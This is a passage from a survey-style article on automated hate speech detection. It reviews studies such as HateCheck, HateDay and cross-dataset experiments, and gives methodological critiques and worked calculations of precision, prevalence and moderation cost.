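| Model | Size of the smaller sets | Best single dataset | Sample from all datasets | All 58,213 tweets |
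|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 5,290 | 0.583 | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| TimeLMs | 1,146 | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.707 |
| RoBERTa | 1,146 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.697 |
| BERT | 2,098 | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.679 |
| Support vector machine | 5,290 | 0.496 | 0.622 | 0.623 |

(The averages printed in the paper for the support vector machine do not match its scores on the individual datasets, so the last row uses those scores instead.)

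With the amount of training data held equal, combining datasets raised the encoders' scores by 0.027 to 0.103. The support vector machine gained more, 0.126, so the benefit of variety is not specific to encoders. Using all the data raised the encoders' scores by a further 0.015 to 0.069 but barely changed the support vector machine's score, although it was trained on 11 times as many tweets.

Some of the gain at equal size may have come from class balance rather than variety. The researchers gave the mixed samples equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, whereas the single datasets kept their original proportions. About a third of the tweets in Measuring Hate Speech, for example, are hateful.

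The larger problem is that the mixture includes training examples from all 12 test datasets, with their topics, search terms and labelling habits, while a model trained on one dataset gets examples only from that dataset. This is hardly a cross-dataset test. The gain shows that one model can learn many datasets at once, which is useful, but not that it will do well on a new one. A stricter experiment would train on all but one of the datasets and test on the one left out.

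The only new data were tweets that the researchers collected on International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022. One expert labelled them, and 20 of the 171 usable tweets were hateful. All five models scored highest on this test after training on the mixed samples, by 0.08 to 0.25 over the best single dataset and by 0.07 to 0.22 over the full combined set. RoBERTa, for instance, scored 0.78 after training on a mixed sample of 1,146 tweets and 0.56 after training on the full set of 58,213.

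Antypas and Camacho-Collados take this as a sign that balanced classes are important, but with only 20 hateful tweets, each one found or missed changes recall by 5 percentage points. The support vector machine trained on all the data scored 0.467, slightly less than it would have scored by flagging nothing.

Training on combined datasets can also make a model worse on one of them. One dataset contains tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, labeled for hatred of political opponents. BERT scored 0.735 on it after training on that dataset alone and 0.605 after training on all the datasets. Conflicting labels could cause this, because tweets labeled hateful in the election dataset may resemble tweets labeled harmless in other datasets. The election tweets also made up a small part of the combined data.

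The advantage of varied training data is clearest for groups that a single dataset barely covers. In another experiment, the models had to name the target of the hate. HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, had only 21 training examples of hate against disabled people. After training on it, none of the models identified any such tweets, so pretraining had not made up for the missing examples. After training on the combined data, all of them had an F1 above 0.7 for this class.

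Training on all the datasets combined also corrected some false alarms. One tweet affectionately used two sexist words to wish a friend a happy birthday. TimeLMs classified it as sexist after training on HateXplain, but not after training on the combined datasets.

### From OLID to MLMA

*From Specialization to Generalization* (August 2026) described encoders of this type as still dominant in hate speech detection. They cost much less to run on every incoming post than a large generative model does. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (July 2026), Ren, Zhao and colleagues tried to measure separately how much performance such a model loses on a new dataset and on a new language.

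One study fine-tuned multilingual BERT on OLID as a two-step cascade. The first step classifies tweets as offensive or not, and the second classifies the target of each offensive tweet as an individual, a group or something else. The study then applied the first step, without further training, to MLMA, a dataset of English, French and Arabic tweets collected by searching for words about identity. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID, and on MLMA it was 0.431 for English, 0.366 for French and 0.254 for Arabic.

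Only the dataset changes between OLID and English MLMA, so Ren and colleagues call that difference the dataset effect. Any further loss in another language is the language effect:

dataset effect = 0.795 − 0.431 = 0.364

language effect, French = 0.431 − 0.366 = 0.065

language effect, Arabic = 0.431 − 0.254 = 0.177

They conclude that the dataset has the largest effect, and attribute this mainly to different annotation standards. OLID's labels emphasise open swearing and insults, while MLMA's also cover indirect discrimination without profanity.

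The calculation doesn't account for how macro-F1 depends on the share of offensive tweets, which is 28% in the OLID test set. In MLMA, Ren and colleagues counted a tweet as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so the share is 88% in English, 80% in French and 73% in Arabic. On OLID the classifier found 68% of the offensive tweets, and its macro-F1 implies that it flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. Even if both rates had stayed the same on MLMA, the classifier's macro-F1 would have changed.

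| Test data | Always "offensive" | Expected with unchanged rates | Measured | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLMA, English | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| MLMA, French | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| MLMA, Arabic | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

About half of the dataset effect in English therefore comes from the class balance. The balance is less extreme in French and Arabic, which hides part of the language effect. After a rough correction for class balance, the dataset effect is 0.18, and the language effect is 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic. Changing the language matters about as much as changing the dataset for French, and more for Arabic. All three measured scores are lower than those of a program that labels every tweet offensive.

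Ren and colleagues then tried to recover the lost performance by fine-tuning the classifier on 500 MLMA tweets in one language. This raised macro-F1 to 0.510 in English, 0.608 in French and 0.684 in Arabic. The English score is only slightly better than labelling every tweet offensive would give. Fine-tuning also made the classifier worse at its original task. Its score on OLID fell from 0.795 to 0.655 after training on Arabic, 0.530 after French and 0.435 after English. The last figure is the average of three runs, which scored 0.248, 0.371 and 0.686.

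Training on OLID tweets together with MLMA tweets in all three languages lowered the OLID score much less. Three ways of mixing them reduced it by 0.032 to 0.041, and raised the scores by 0.08 to 0.11 in English, 0.20 to 0.27 in French and 0.40 to 0.43 in Arabic. Ren and colleagues interpret the loss on OLID as a result of covering several languages with one model of fixed size. MLMA's different labels could explain it equally well, since every mixture added both new languages and different labels. Adding only the English part of MLMA would have separated the two explanations.

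## HateCheck: which sentences defeat a contextual encoder

A low score on another team's dataset does not show what kind of sentence a classifier fails on. To find out, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short English sentences and sorted them into 29 tests, each covering one ability. They listed 59 candidate abilities from earlier error analyses and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They kept only those with a clear right answer, which excluded humour.

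Eighteen of the tests contain hate speech, such as threats and slurs. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Most of the sentences come from templates that a program filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers discarded the sentence and all others from its template.

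### Four classifiers on HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on Davidson's tweets and another on Founta's, counting everything except hate speech as harmless. On held-out tweets, the models had macro-F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.70. The researchers also tested two commercial services, Perspective API (using its score for attacks on identity) and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system classified correctly in the most revealing tests.

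| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hatred ("I hate [group]") | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit insult ("[group] belong in a zoo") | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Letters replaced by digits | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
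| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise ("I love [group]") | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Swearing at nobody | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
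| All 29 tests | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

About 69% of the sentences are hateful, so a program that labelled every sentence hateful would have been right more often than either BERT model. Balanced accuracy, the average of a program's accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones, removes this advantage, because any program that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The BERT models score 0.56 and 0.57 on this measure, Perspective 0.69 and SiftNinja 0.48. SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences mainly because it seldom flagged anything.

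Some of the BERT models' false alarms may come from the training procedure. Only about 5% of the training tweets were hateful, and the researchers gave those tweets extra weight, which makes a classifier more likely to flag text as hateful. The tests also contain far fewer distinct wordings than sentences. For instance, the 133 sentences with negated hate use 19 wordings, each repeated with seven group names.

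### Context that the classifier can represent but does not use

Sentence A from earlier, "we do not hate them, they are human", is negated hate. BERT, unlike a bag-of-words, can represent the difference between it and sentence B. Yet the BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 87% of the negated sentences and 89% of the plain expressions of hatred. The two rates were also less than 3 percentage points apart for the other BERT model and for Perspective.

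The group names explain part of the error on negated sentences. The model trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 79% of neutral sentences that mentioned a group, so it would have flagged many of the negated ones whatever else they contained. But Perspective flagged only 16% of the neutral sentences and 96% of the negated ones, so the hateful phrase must have been the trigger.

Fine-tuning teaches an encoder to use context only where context reduces errors on the training posts. In logistic regression, a feature that is zero in every training post never gains any weight. An encoder's parameters don't each correspond to a single feature, but the principle is similar. If hardly any training tweet says that a group does not deserve to die, the classifier can react to "deserves to die" alone and make almost no extra errors in training.

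HateCheck cannot prove this explanation, since it records only a system's answers, and a wrong answer could also come from a limit of the architecture. The better evidence is that two models with the same architecture made different mistakes. Their results on reclaimed slurs depended almost entirely on the word:

| Reclaimed word | Sentences | BERT, Davidson's tweets: correct | BERT, Founta's tweets: correct |
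|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word ending in "-a" | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| "Bitch" | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| Two other homophobic slurs | 32 | 0 | 2 |

Davidson's coders tended to label homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist slurs as offensive, which counted as non-hateful here. The model trained on their data could therefore classify every reclaimed use of "bitch" correctly without recognising that the word had been reclaimed. The coders' labelling probably also explains why this model classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. The model trained on Founta's tweets did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%.

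A word list would have done slightly better on slurs than the encoders. HateCheck has 144 sentences with hateful slurs, 81 with reclaimed ones and 30 with harmless words that look the same, as in "I had this queer feeling". A list containing all these words would flag all 255 sentences and be right about 144. The two BERT models classified 139 and 107 correctly, and Perspective classified 137 correctly. The encoders avoided some of the list's false alarms, but they missed enough hateful slurs to get fewer sentences right overall.

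### Measuring and reducing the reliance on group names

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues measured how strongly BERT reacts to identity terms and then changed its training to weaken the reaction. They first trained a bag-of-words logistic regression on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and picked 25 identity words from its most heavily weighted features, including "muslim", "homosexual" and "black". The older model was useful for finding these words because anyone can read its weights directly.

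To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these words and assumed that none was hateful, apart from possible quotations. BERT, fine-tuned on the Gab posts, flagged 22% of them as hateful. One false alarm was a sentence saying that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". The bag-of-words model flagged 24%, so BERT's use of context made almost no difference to this kind of error.

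BERT has no single weight for a word, so the researchers estimated each word's influence by deleting it. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate" on a text x. The importance of a word w is

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

where the average runs over many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words around w. Suppose that deleting "muslim" lowers the score from 2.0 to 0.5 in one version and from 1.2 to 0.3 in another. The importance of "muslim" is then (1.5 + 0.9)/2 = 1.2.

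During fine-tuning, the researchers added a penalty for the importance of every identity word in the text:

loss = ordinary classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

With α = 0.1, the word in the example adds 0.1 × 1.2² = 0.144 to the loss. That is about the ordinary loss when the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.87, so the penalty is large enough to influence training. Because φ averages over many contexts, the penalty applies to the effect a group name has wherever it appears, but the classifier can still react to the name in combination with particular words.

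Kennedy and colleagues compared this with deleting the identity words from all texts. They repeated the experiment with sentences from the Stormfront forum, ten identity words and 5,000 news articles. The BERT figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Classifier | F1 on Gab | News articles flagged | F1 on Stormfront | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.596 | 24.4% | 0.452 | 33.2% |
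| BERT | 0.679 | 22.2% | 0.554 | 7.7% |
| BERT, identity words deleted | 0.634 | 10.2% | 0.546 | 7.5% |
| BERT, penalty with α = 0.1 | 0.695 | 16.8% | 0.556 | 6.1% |
| BERT, penalty with α = 1 | 0.667 | 9.9% | 0.550 | 4.6% |

The stronger penalty cut the Gab classifier's false alarms on the news articles by more than half and lowered F1 by only 0.012. Deleting the words reduced false alarms about as much but lowered F1 by 0.045, mostly because the classifier missed more hate speech. The weaker penalty appears to improve both measures, but the gain in F1 is small compared with the variation between runs.

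After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of the most influential words and "homosexuality" fell 1,368. "Infection" and "poisoned" rose, which suggests that the classifier relied more on what a post said about a group. However, the penalty applies only to words on its list, so the classifier would still react to a group name missing from the list.

Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, had less success with hiding group names during training. Accuracy barely changed (0.694 against 0.689), and two of their three measures of bias got slightly worse, including the one for false alarms on posts that mention a group. They plausibly explain that a classifier sometimes needs the name to tell whether a sentence is hateful. For example, a sentence that calls something irritating and says "we must get rid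 of them" is hateful if it refers to Muslims but harmless if it refers to mosquitoes.

### Hate without a slur

A classifier that relies on single words should have the most trouble with hate speech in which no single word signals hate. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of such posts from tweets by prominent American hate groups. They removed tweets that contained a listed swear word or slur and tweets that Davidson's classifier labelled offensive. Crowd workers then sorted the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. One example of implicit hate is "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white."

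The researchers trained classifiers to separate implicit hate from harmless tweets. Their published figures imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so labeling every tweet hateful would give an F1 of 0.53.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Perspective API | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| N-grams, support vector machine | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
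| BERT | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| BERT, extra paraphrased examples | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| The same with ConceptNet vectors | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Perspective, which was not trained on these tweets, did little better than flagging every tweet. BERT beat the n-grams by 0.045, entirely through higher precision, as it found slightly less of the implicit hate. Its recall exceeded that of the n-grams only after the researchers added paraphrases of the training tweets, which they made by translating the tweets into Russian and back.

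Adding stored facts to BERT did not help. ElSherief and colleagues joined BERT's 768 numbers for a tweet to an average of ConceptNet's vectors for the words in it, then passed the result to a small neural network. F1 fell slightly, and it fell from 0.59 to 0.54 on the harder task of naming the type of implicit hate. Vectors from Wikidata, another database of facts, did no better. Brook and Markov's later results with ConceptNet were little better.

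The researchers read 100 hateful tweets that their best model had missed. Of these, 25 expressed hostility through how they framed a person or group, as in a headline about three convicted Muslims. Another 19 expressed it through the link between two statements, as in "I like him and he's white". Another 15 contained coded symbols, such as the triple parentheses that antisemites put around names. A regularly updated list could catch those symbols.

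The model missed 36% of the tweets that incited violence by celebrating a hate group or its ideology, and 30% of those that presented white people as the real victims of racism. It missed only 6% of threats, 9% of ironic tweets and 12% of claims of inferiority. These last three categories may be harder than their low miss rates suggest, because they had few examples at first and the researchers added tweets that a BERT classifier had picked out, along with posts from other datasets. Words such as "Jew" and "Black" also tended to make the model flag harmless tweets.

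### More abusive text, or a lexicon

One way to adapt an encoder is to train it further on unlabelled text of the kind it will classify. HateBERT, released in 2021, is BERT-base after further masked-word training on 43 million tokens from communities that Reddit had banned for hateful or abusive content. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) reports that HateBERT outperformed ordinary BERT on three datasets, including those of OffensEval 2019 and HatEval.

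This kind of training teaches an encoder how abusive communities use words, including words that are rare in books and on Wikipedia. It uses no labels, so it cannot teach the classifier that quoting an insult differs from making one. It may even strengthen the link between group names and abuse, because those communities often mentioned the groups to attack them. A similar step barely raised the score of Wiedemann and colleagues' RoBERTa in OffensEval 2020, though that test was easy.

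HurtBERT (2020) instead adds features from a lexicon of offensive words to BERT, so the classifier receives direct evidence that a listed word is present, even if the word was rare in the training posts. This could help with the hateful slurs that BERT missed in HateCheck, but the classifier receives the same evidence when someone reclaims or quotes a slur. A lexicon also misses new coded terms. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), which tested HurtBERT and five other models, gives the example of "salads", an ordinary word that users have turned into a term of hate.

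The most favourable result for a lexicon comes from Brazil, with a classifier that does not use an encoder. Vargas, Góes and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection*, listed 1,000 offensive Portuguese expressions and marked whether each depends on context. "Useless" depends on context because it can describe a phone as well as insult a person. In a bag-of-words, they multiplied the counts of context-dependent expressions by 2 and those of always offensive ones by 3. A small neural network trained on these values had a macro-F1 of 0.85 for hate speech, compared with 0.65 for the same network on plain word counts and 0.70 for a multilingual BERT.

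This comparison is unfair to BERT because the researchers took the expressions from the same 7,000 Instagram comments they used for testing. The list therefore covered insults in the test comments, as Smokey's word lists did for Spertus's held-back messages. Most of the "hate speech" was also hostility towards political parties, which accounted for 496 of the 727 comments. For offensive language, where the classifiers had many more training comments, plain word counts did about as well as BERT on these Portuguese comments, with a best score of 0.87 against BERT's 0.86. Adding the lexicon raised the best word-count score only to 0.88.

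### HateCheck in 2026

Large language models now classify nearly all of HateCheck's test cases correctly. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested several models, giving them HateCheck's definition of hate speech and no training examples. The first three scores in the table are calculated from the accuracies that Röttger and colleagues published, and the others come from the 2026 study.

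| System | Macro-F1 on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on Davidson's tweets | 0.56 |
| BERT trained on Founta's tweets | 0.56 |
| Perspective, December 2020 | 0.70 |
| Laya, built on the encoder ModernBERT | 0.70 |
| CoPE, a language model trained to apply written policies | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.98 |

Laya is a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, so its score does not show what a modern encoder could do after fine-tuning on hate speech. The HateCheck sentences have also been public for years, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

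Models improved on some tests later than on others. Melis and colleagues tested three smaller language models in 2025. Llama-3 was wrong on 37% of the negated-hate sentences, compared with 87% and 88% for the two BERT models. But it was wrong on 94% of the sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, and the other two models in that study were wrong on 77% and 85%. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), four newer models had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 to 0.97. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still misjudged 27 of the 173 quotations, and in some of these cases its explanation correctly identified the text as a quotation.

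Two of the four models still missed hate against women more often than they missed the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, which labeled "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Supplying a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

Other errors come from differing definitions of hate speech. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage." The models labeled them hate speech, but HateCheck applies that label only to abuse that targets a protected group.

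Slurs remain difficult in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and omits reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. *From Specialization to Generalization* reports that HIPPO, a generative model fine-tuned on English datasets, classified the harmless sentences almost perfectly across languages but did poorly on hateful slurs.

A model with a near-perfect score on HateCheck can do much worse on ordinary posts, whose meaning and labels are less clear. In the study by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter was 0.68. Decider, a much smaller model that scored only 0.73 on HateCheck, reached 0.80 on the same comments.

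## HateDay: detectors on an ordinary day of Twitter

Hate speech is much rarer on an ordinary day of Twitter than in the datasets researchers use to train and test classifiers. About 42% of the SemEval tweets that Arango and colleagues used were hateful, as were 69% of the HateCheck sentences. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found in *HateDay* (2024) that an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful in random samples from a single day, and that existing detectors did much worse on those samples than on research datasets.

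### Why research datasets contain so much hate

The main reason is the cost of labelling. For *NaijaHate* (2024), Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues labelled 30,000 randomly chosen Nigerian tweets and found that 0.16% were hateful, or about 48. At that rate, a team would have to label about 625,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

The researchers therefore collected their training tweets in two other ways. They searched for 89 hate-related terms and 45 group names, and about a third of the tweets in the resulting sample were hateful. They also fine-tuned an encoder on those tweets, applied it to 100 million others, labelled 100 of the tweets it scored highly and added them to its training data. After 25 rounds of this, they had a second sample, about a quarter of it hateful.

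Searching also changes which kinds of hateful tweets are in the data. In the random sample, 94% of the hateful tweets contained none of the search terms, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample and 73% in the sample found with the encoder's help. A classifier tested only on the keyword sample would be tested on few hateful tweets without search terms, the most common kind on Nigerian Twitter.

### One day, twelve samples

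HateDay starts from all public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. A program collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared, so Twitter had little time to remove anything. Tonneau and colleagues dropped the retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 each for India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, using the locations in users' profiles.

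Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority vote determined the final label. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, though high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every tweet is neutral.

Hateful tweets made up 1.7% of the Indian sample, 1.0% of the German-language sample, 0.5% of the American, 0.4% of the English-language and 0.2% of the Kenyan. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Political groups were the target of 66% of the hate in German, and religious groups were the target of 41% of the hate in India.

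### What rare hate does to precision

Take a classifier that finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 1% of 10,000 posts are hateful, it flags 80 of the 100 hateful posts and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 80 of the 575 flagged posts, or 14%, are hateful. In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false alarm rate f,

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The same classifier gives these results at other levels of prevalence:

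| 10,000 posts from | Prevalence | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword search | 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| HateDay, India | 1.7% | 136 | 492 | 22% |
| HateDay, average | 0.7% | 56 | 497 | 10% |
| HateDay, English | 0.4% | 32 | 498 | 6% |
| HateDay, Kenya | 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 3% |

At the average prevalence of hate speech, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.56% for half of the flagged posts to be hateful.

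The rarity of the target class affects how moderators should read a classifier's scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores are normalised to a dataset in which half of the comments are toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one in such a dataset. In a collection where 0.7% of the posts belong to the target class, the same score would mean odds of 9 × 0.007/0.993, or a probability of 6%.

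### Average precision on research data and on HateDay

Tonneau and colleagues compared detectors by average precision, which requires no threshold. They ranked the posts from highest score to lowest, calculated the precision at each hateful post's rank, and averaged those values. If three hateful posts rank 1st, 4th and 10th, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10)/3 = 0.60. If many more harmless posts push the same three down to 10th, 40th and 100th, average precision falls to 0.06.

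A random ranking therefore scores about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on research datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Some of that drop comes from the lower share of hate in HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues kept the original share of hate in the research datasets, so the comparison does not separate this effect from a weaker ability to rank ordinary tweets.

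For each language or country, the researchers tested up to five of the most downloaded open models trained to detect hate speech, mostly encoders the size of BERT-base. They also tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity and two generative models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, which received instructions but no training examples. The table gives average precision in percent and includes the open model that scored best on HateDay.

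| Language | Perspective, research data | Perspective, HateDay | Open model, research data | Open model, HateDay | Llama 3.1, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 | 25.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 10.1 | 38.2 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 | 35.7 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| German | 53.6 | 18.8 | 64.3 | 19.3 | 5.8 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 | 90.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 | 18.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
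| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 | 54.9 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | 6.5 | 32.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

(Perspective did not officially support Turkish. For its score on English research data, the paper prints 58.9 in one table and 52.9 in another.)

The Indonesian encoder's fall from 90.2% to 3.5% probably exaggerates the problem. The research data combined all the public datasets for a language, so they may well have included posts the encoder was trained on.

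A high score on HateCheck did not guarantee a high score on HateDay either. A RoBERTa model scored 98.7% on the English HateCheck sentences but 4.2% on English HateDay tweets. A BERTweet model scored 82.2% and 9.0% on the same two sets. Because so few of the tweets were hateful, the HateDay scores are uncertain by about 2 and 4 percentage points respectively, and BERTweet may not be better than RoBERTa on HateDay.

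The comparison was somewhat unfair to the generative models. The researchers asked each model about a tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This allowed only four possible scores, so a model could not rank flagged tweets that had received the same number of "hateful" answers.

Perspective beat the open models in every language except German, where they scored about the same. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's lead to Jigsaw designing it to work on unfamiliar text. In Nigeria, however, an encoder fine-tuned on the NaijaHate tweets scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. The encoder had an advantage because HateDay's annotation guidelines drew partly on NaijaHate's.

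The earlier Nigerian experiments also suggest that training data strongly affects performance. XLM-T, an encoder pretrained on tweets in many languages, scored 84.2% on held-out posts after fine-tuning on HateXplain, but only 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. Fine-tuning it on Nigerian tweets about a single target, Fulani herdsmen, raised its score on the random tweets only to 3.3%. DeBERTa, fine-tuned on NaijaHate's more varied training tweets, reached 29.7%. GPT-3.5, without training examples, scored 3.1%.

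### Offensive tweets and missing targets

To explain the low scores, Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. On average, 32% were offensive but not hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, these offensive tweets outnumbered the hateful ones. Davidson and colleagues had described this confusion between offensive and hateful language in 2017, but it hurts performance more on a platform where offensive tweets are many times as common as hateful ones.

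Some neutral tweets also scored high. One asked whether it was a political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others would have been hateful with a few letters changed. Many were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the tweet they answered.

The researchers counted a hateful tweet as missed if its score was not in the top 1%. Political hate was overrepresented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in 7. The annotators also disagreed more often about the missed tweets than about hateful tweets in general.

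Political hate is common on Twitter but rare in research datasets. To measure such mismatches, the researchers compared two lists for each language or country, the share of datasets that cover each type of target and the share of actual hate aimed at it. They used cosine similarity:

similarity = a · b / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose that 60% of the hate somewhere is political, 10% religious and 30% about gender, while the shares in the datasets are 10%, 50% and 40%. The cosine similarity is 0.23/(0.68 × 0.65) = 0.52, where 1 means identical proportions.

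Across the 12 samples, the best detector's average precision had a correlation of 0.76 with this similarity. Its correlation with the number of labelled posts available was −0.47, which was not significant. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that covering the right targets matters more than collecting more data.

That is plausible, but 12 samples are weak evidence for it. Perspective was the best detector in ten of them, and its training data is not public, so that data may not have the mismatch found in public datasets. India had a good match and the highest score, 42.9%, but it also had the most hate, and higher prevalence raises average precision by itself.

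### How many posts people would have to read

No detector had both precision and recall above 50% on any sample, whatever the threshold. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should not let public models remove posts automatically, because they would leave much of the hate online and delete harmless posts, including some that argue against hate. They then calculated how much people would have to read if a model only selected posts for review:

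share of posts reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

To find more than 80% of the hate, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day for English alone. At the average prevalence, 1,000 reviewed tweets would contain about 56 hateful ones. Reviewing only 1% of all tweets would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. The researchers consider human review more accurate than automatic removal but doubt that it is practical at this scale, partly because reading so much abuse can harm the reviewers.

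### GPT-5.1 and a larger sample

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a later study of tweets from the same day, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues enlarged the random samples to 30,000 tweets each and added samples weighted towards tweets with many early reactions. They labelled the tweets by Twitter's own rules. The average prevalence of hate speech across the eight languages was 0.29%.

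Much of the difference from the earlier 0.7% seems to come from political hate, which the new definition leaves out. Excluding political hate would lower the German figure in HateDay from 1.0% to about 0.34%. The new German sample had 74 hateful tweets in 30,000, or 0.25%.

GPT-5.1, given a definition and no training examples, achieved high recall only at very low precision. The definition covered age, disability and caste, which were not on the annotators' list of protected characteristics, and this difference may explain some of its false alarms. Its result also does not settle how the newer GPT-6 models, which nearly solved HateCheck, would do on random tweets.

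Perspective was again the best of the trained detectors in every language, with an average precision between 2% in Turkish and 31% in French. Prevalence does not explain all of this variation, because hate was rarer in Portuguese than in English (0.11% against 0.19%) but Perspective scored higher in Portuguese (21% against 11%). Annotators agreed only moderately on the three labels, with a kappa of 0.50, which limits how closely any detector can match them.

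Detectors were more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers simulated a system in which moderators review tweets in order of

priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

where early engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement, so their priority was zero. The most popular 11% attracted 80% of all the engagement with hate.

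This system would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hate, averaged over six languages, with the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023. Preventing 80% of that engagement in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, if three people read each tweet at 100 tweets an hour. For English alone, it would cost 1.3%. Tonneau and colleagues call this financially feasible, which is more optimistic than the conclusion in HateDay. Much of the change comes from the new goal of preventing engagement, since reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue.

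The simulation is optimistic in that it uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to choose tweets for review and to measure how much engagement the review prevents. In practice, that engagement would already have happened by the time of the review, and a hateful tweet that nobody noticed at first could still spread later.

### The end of Perspective

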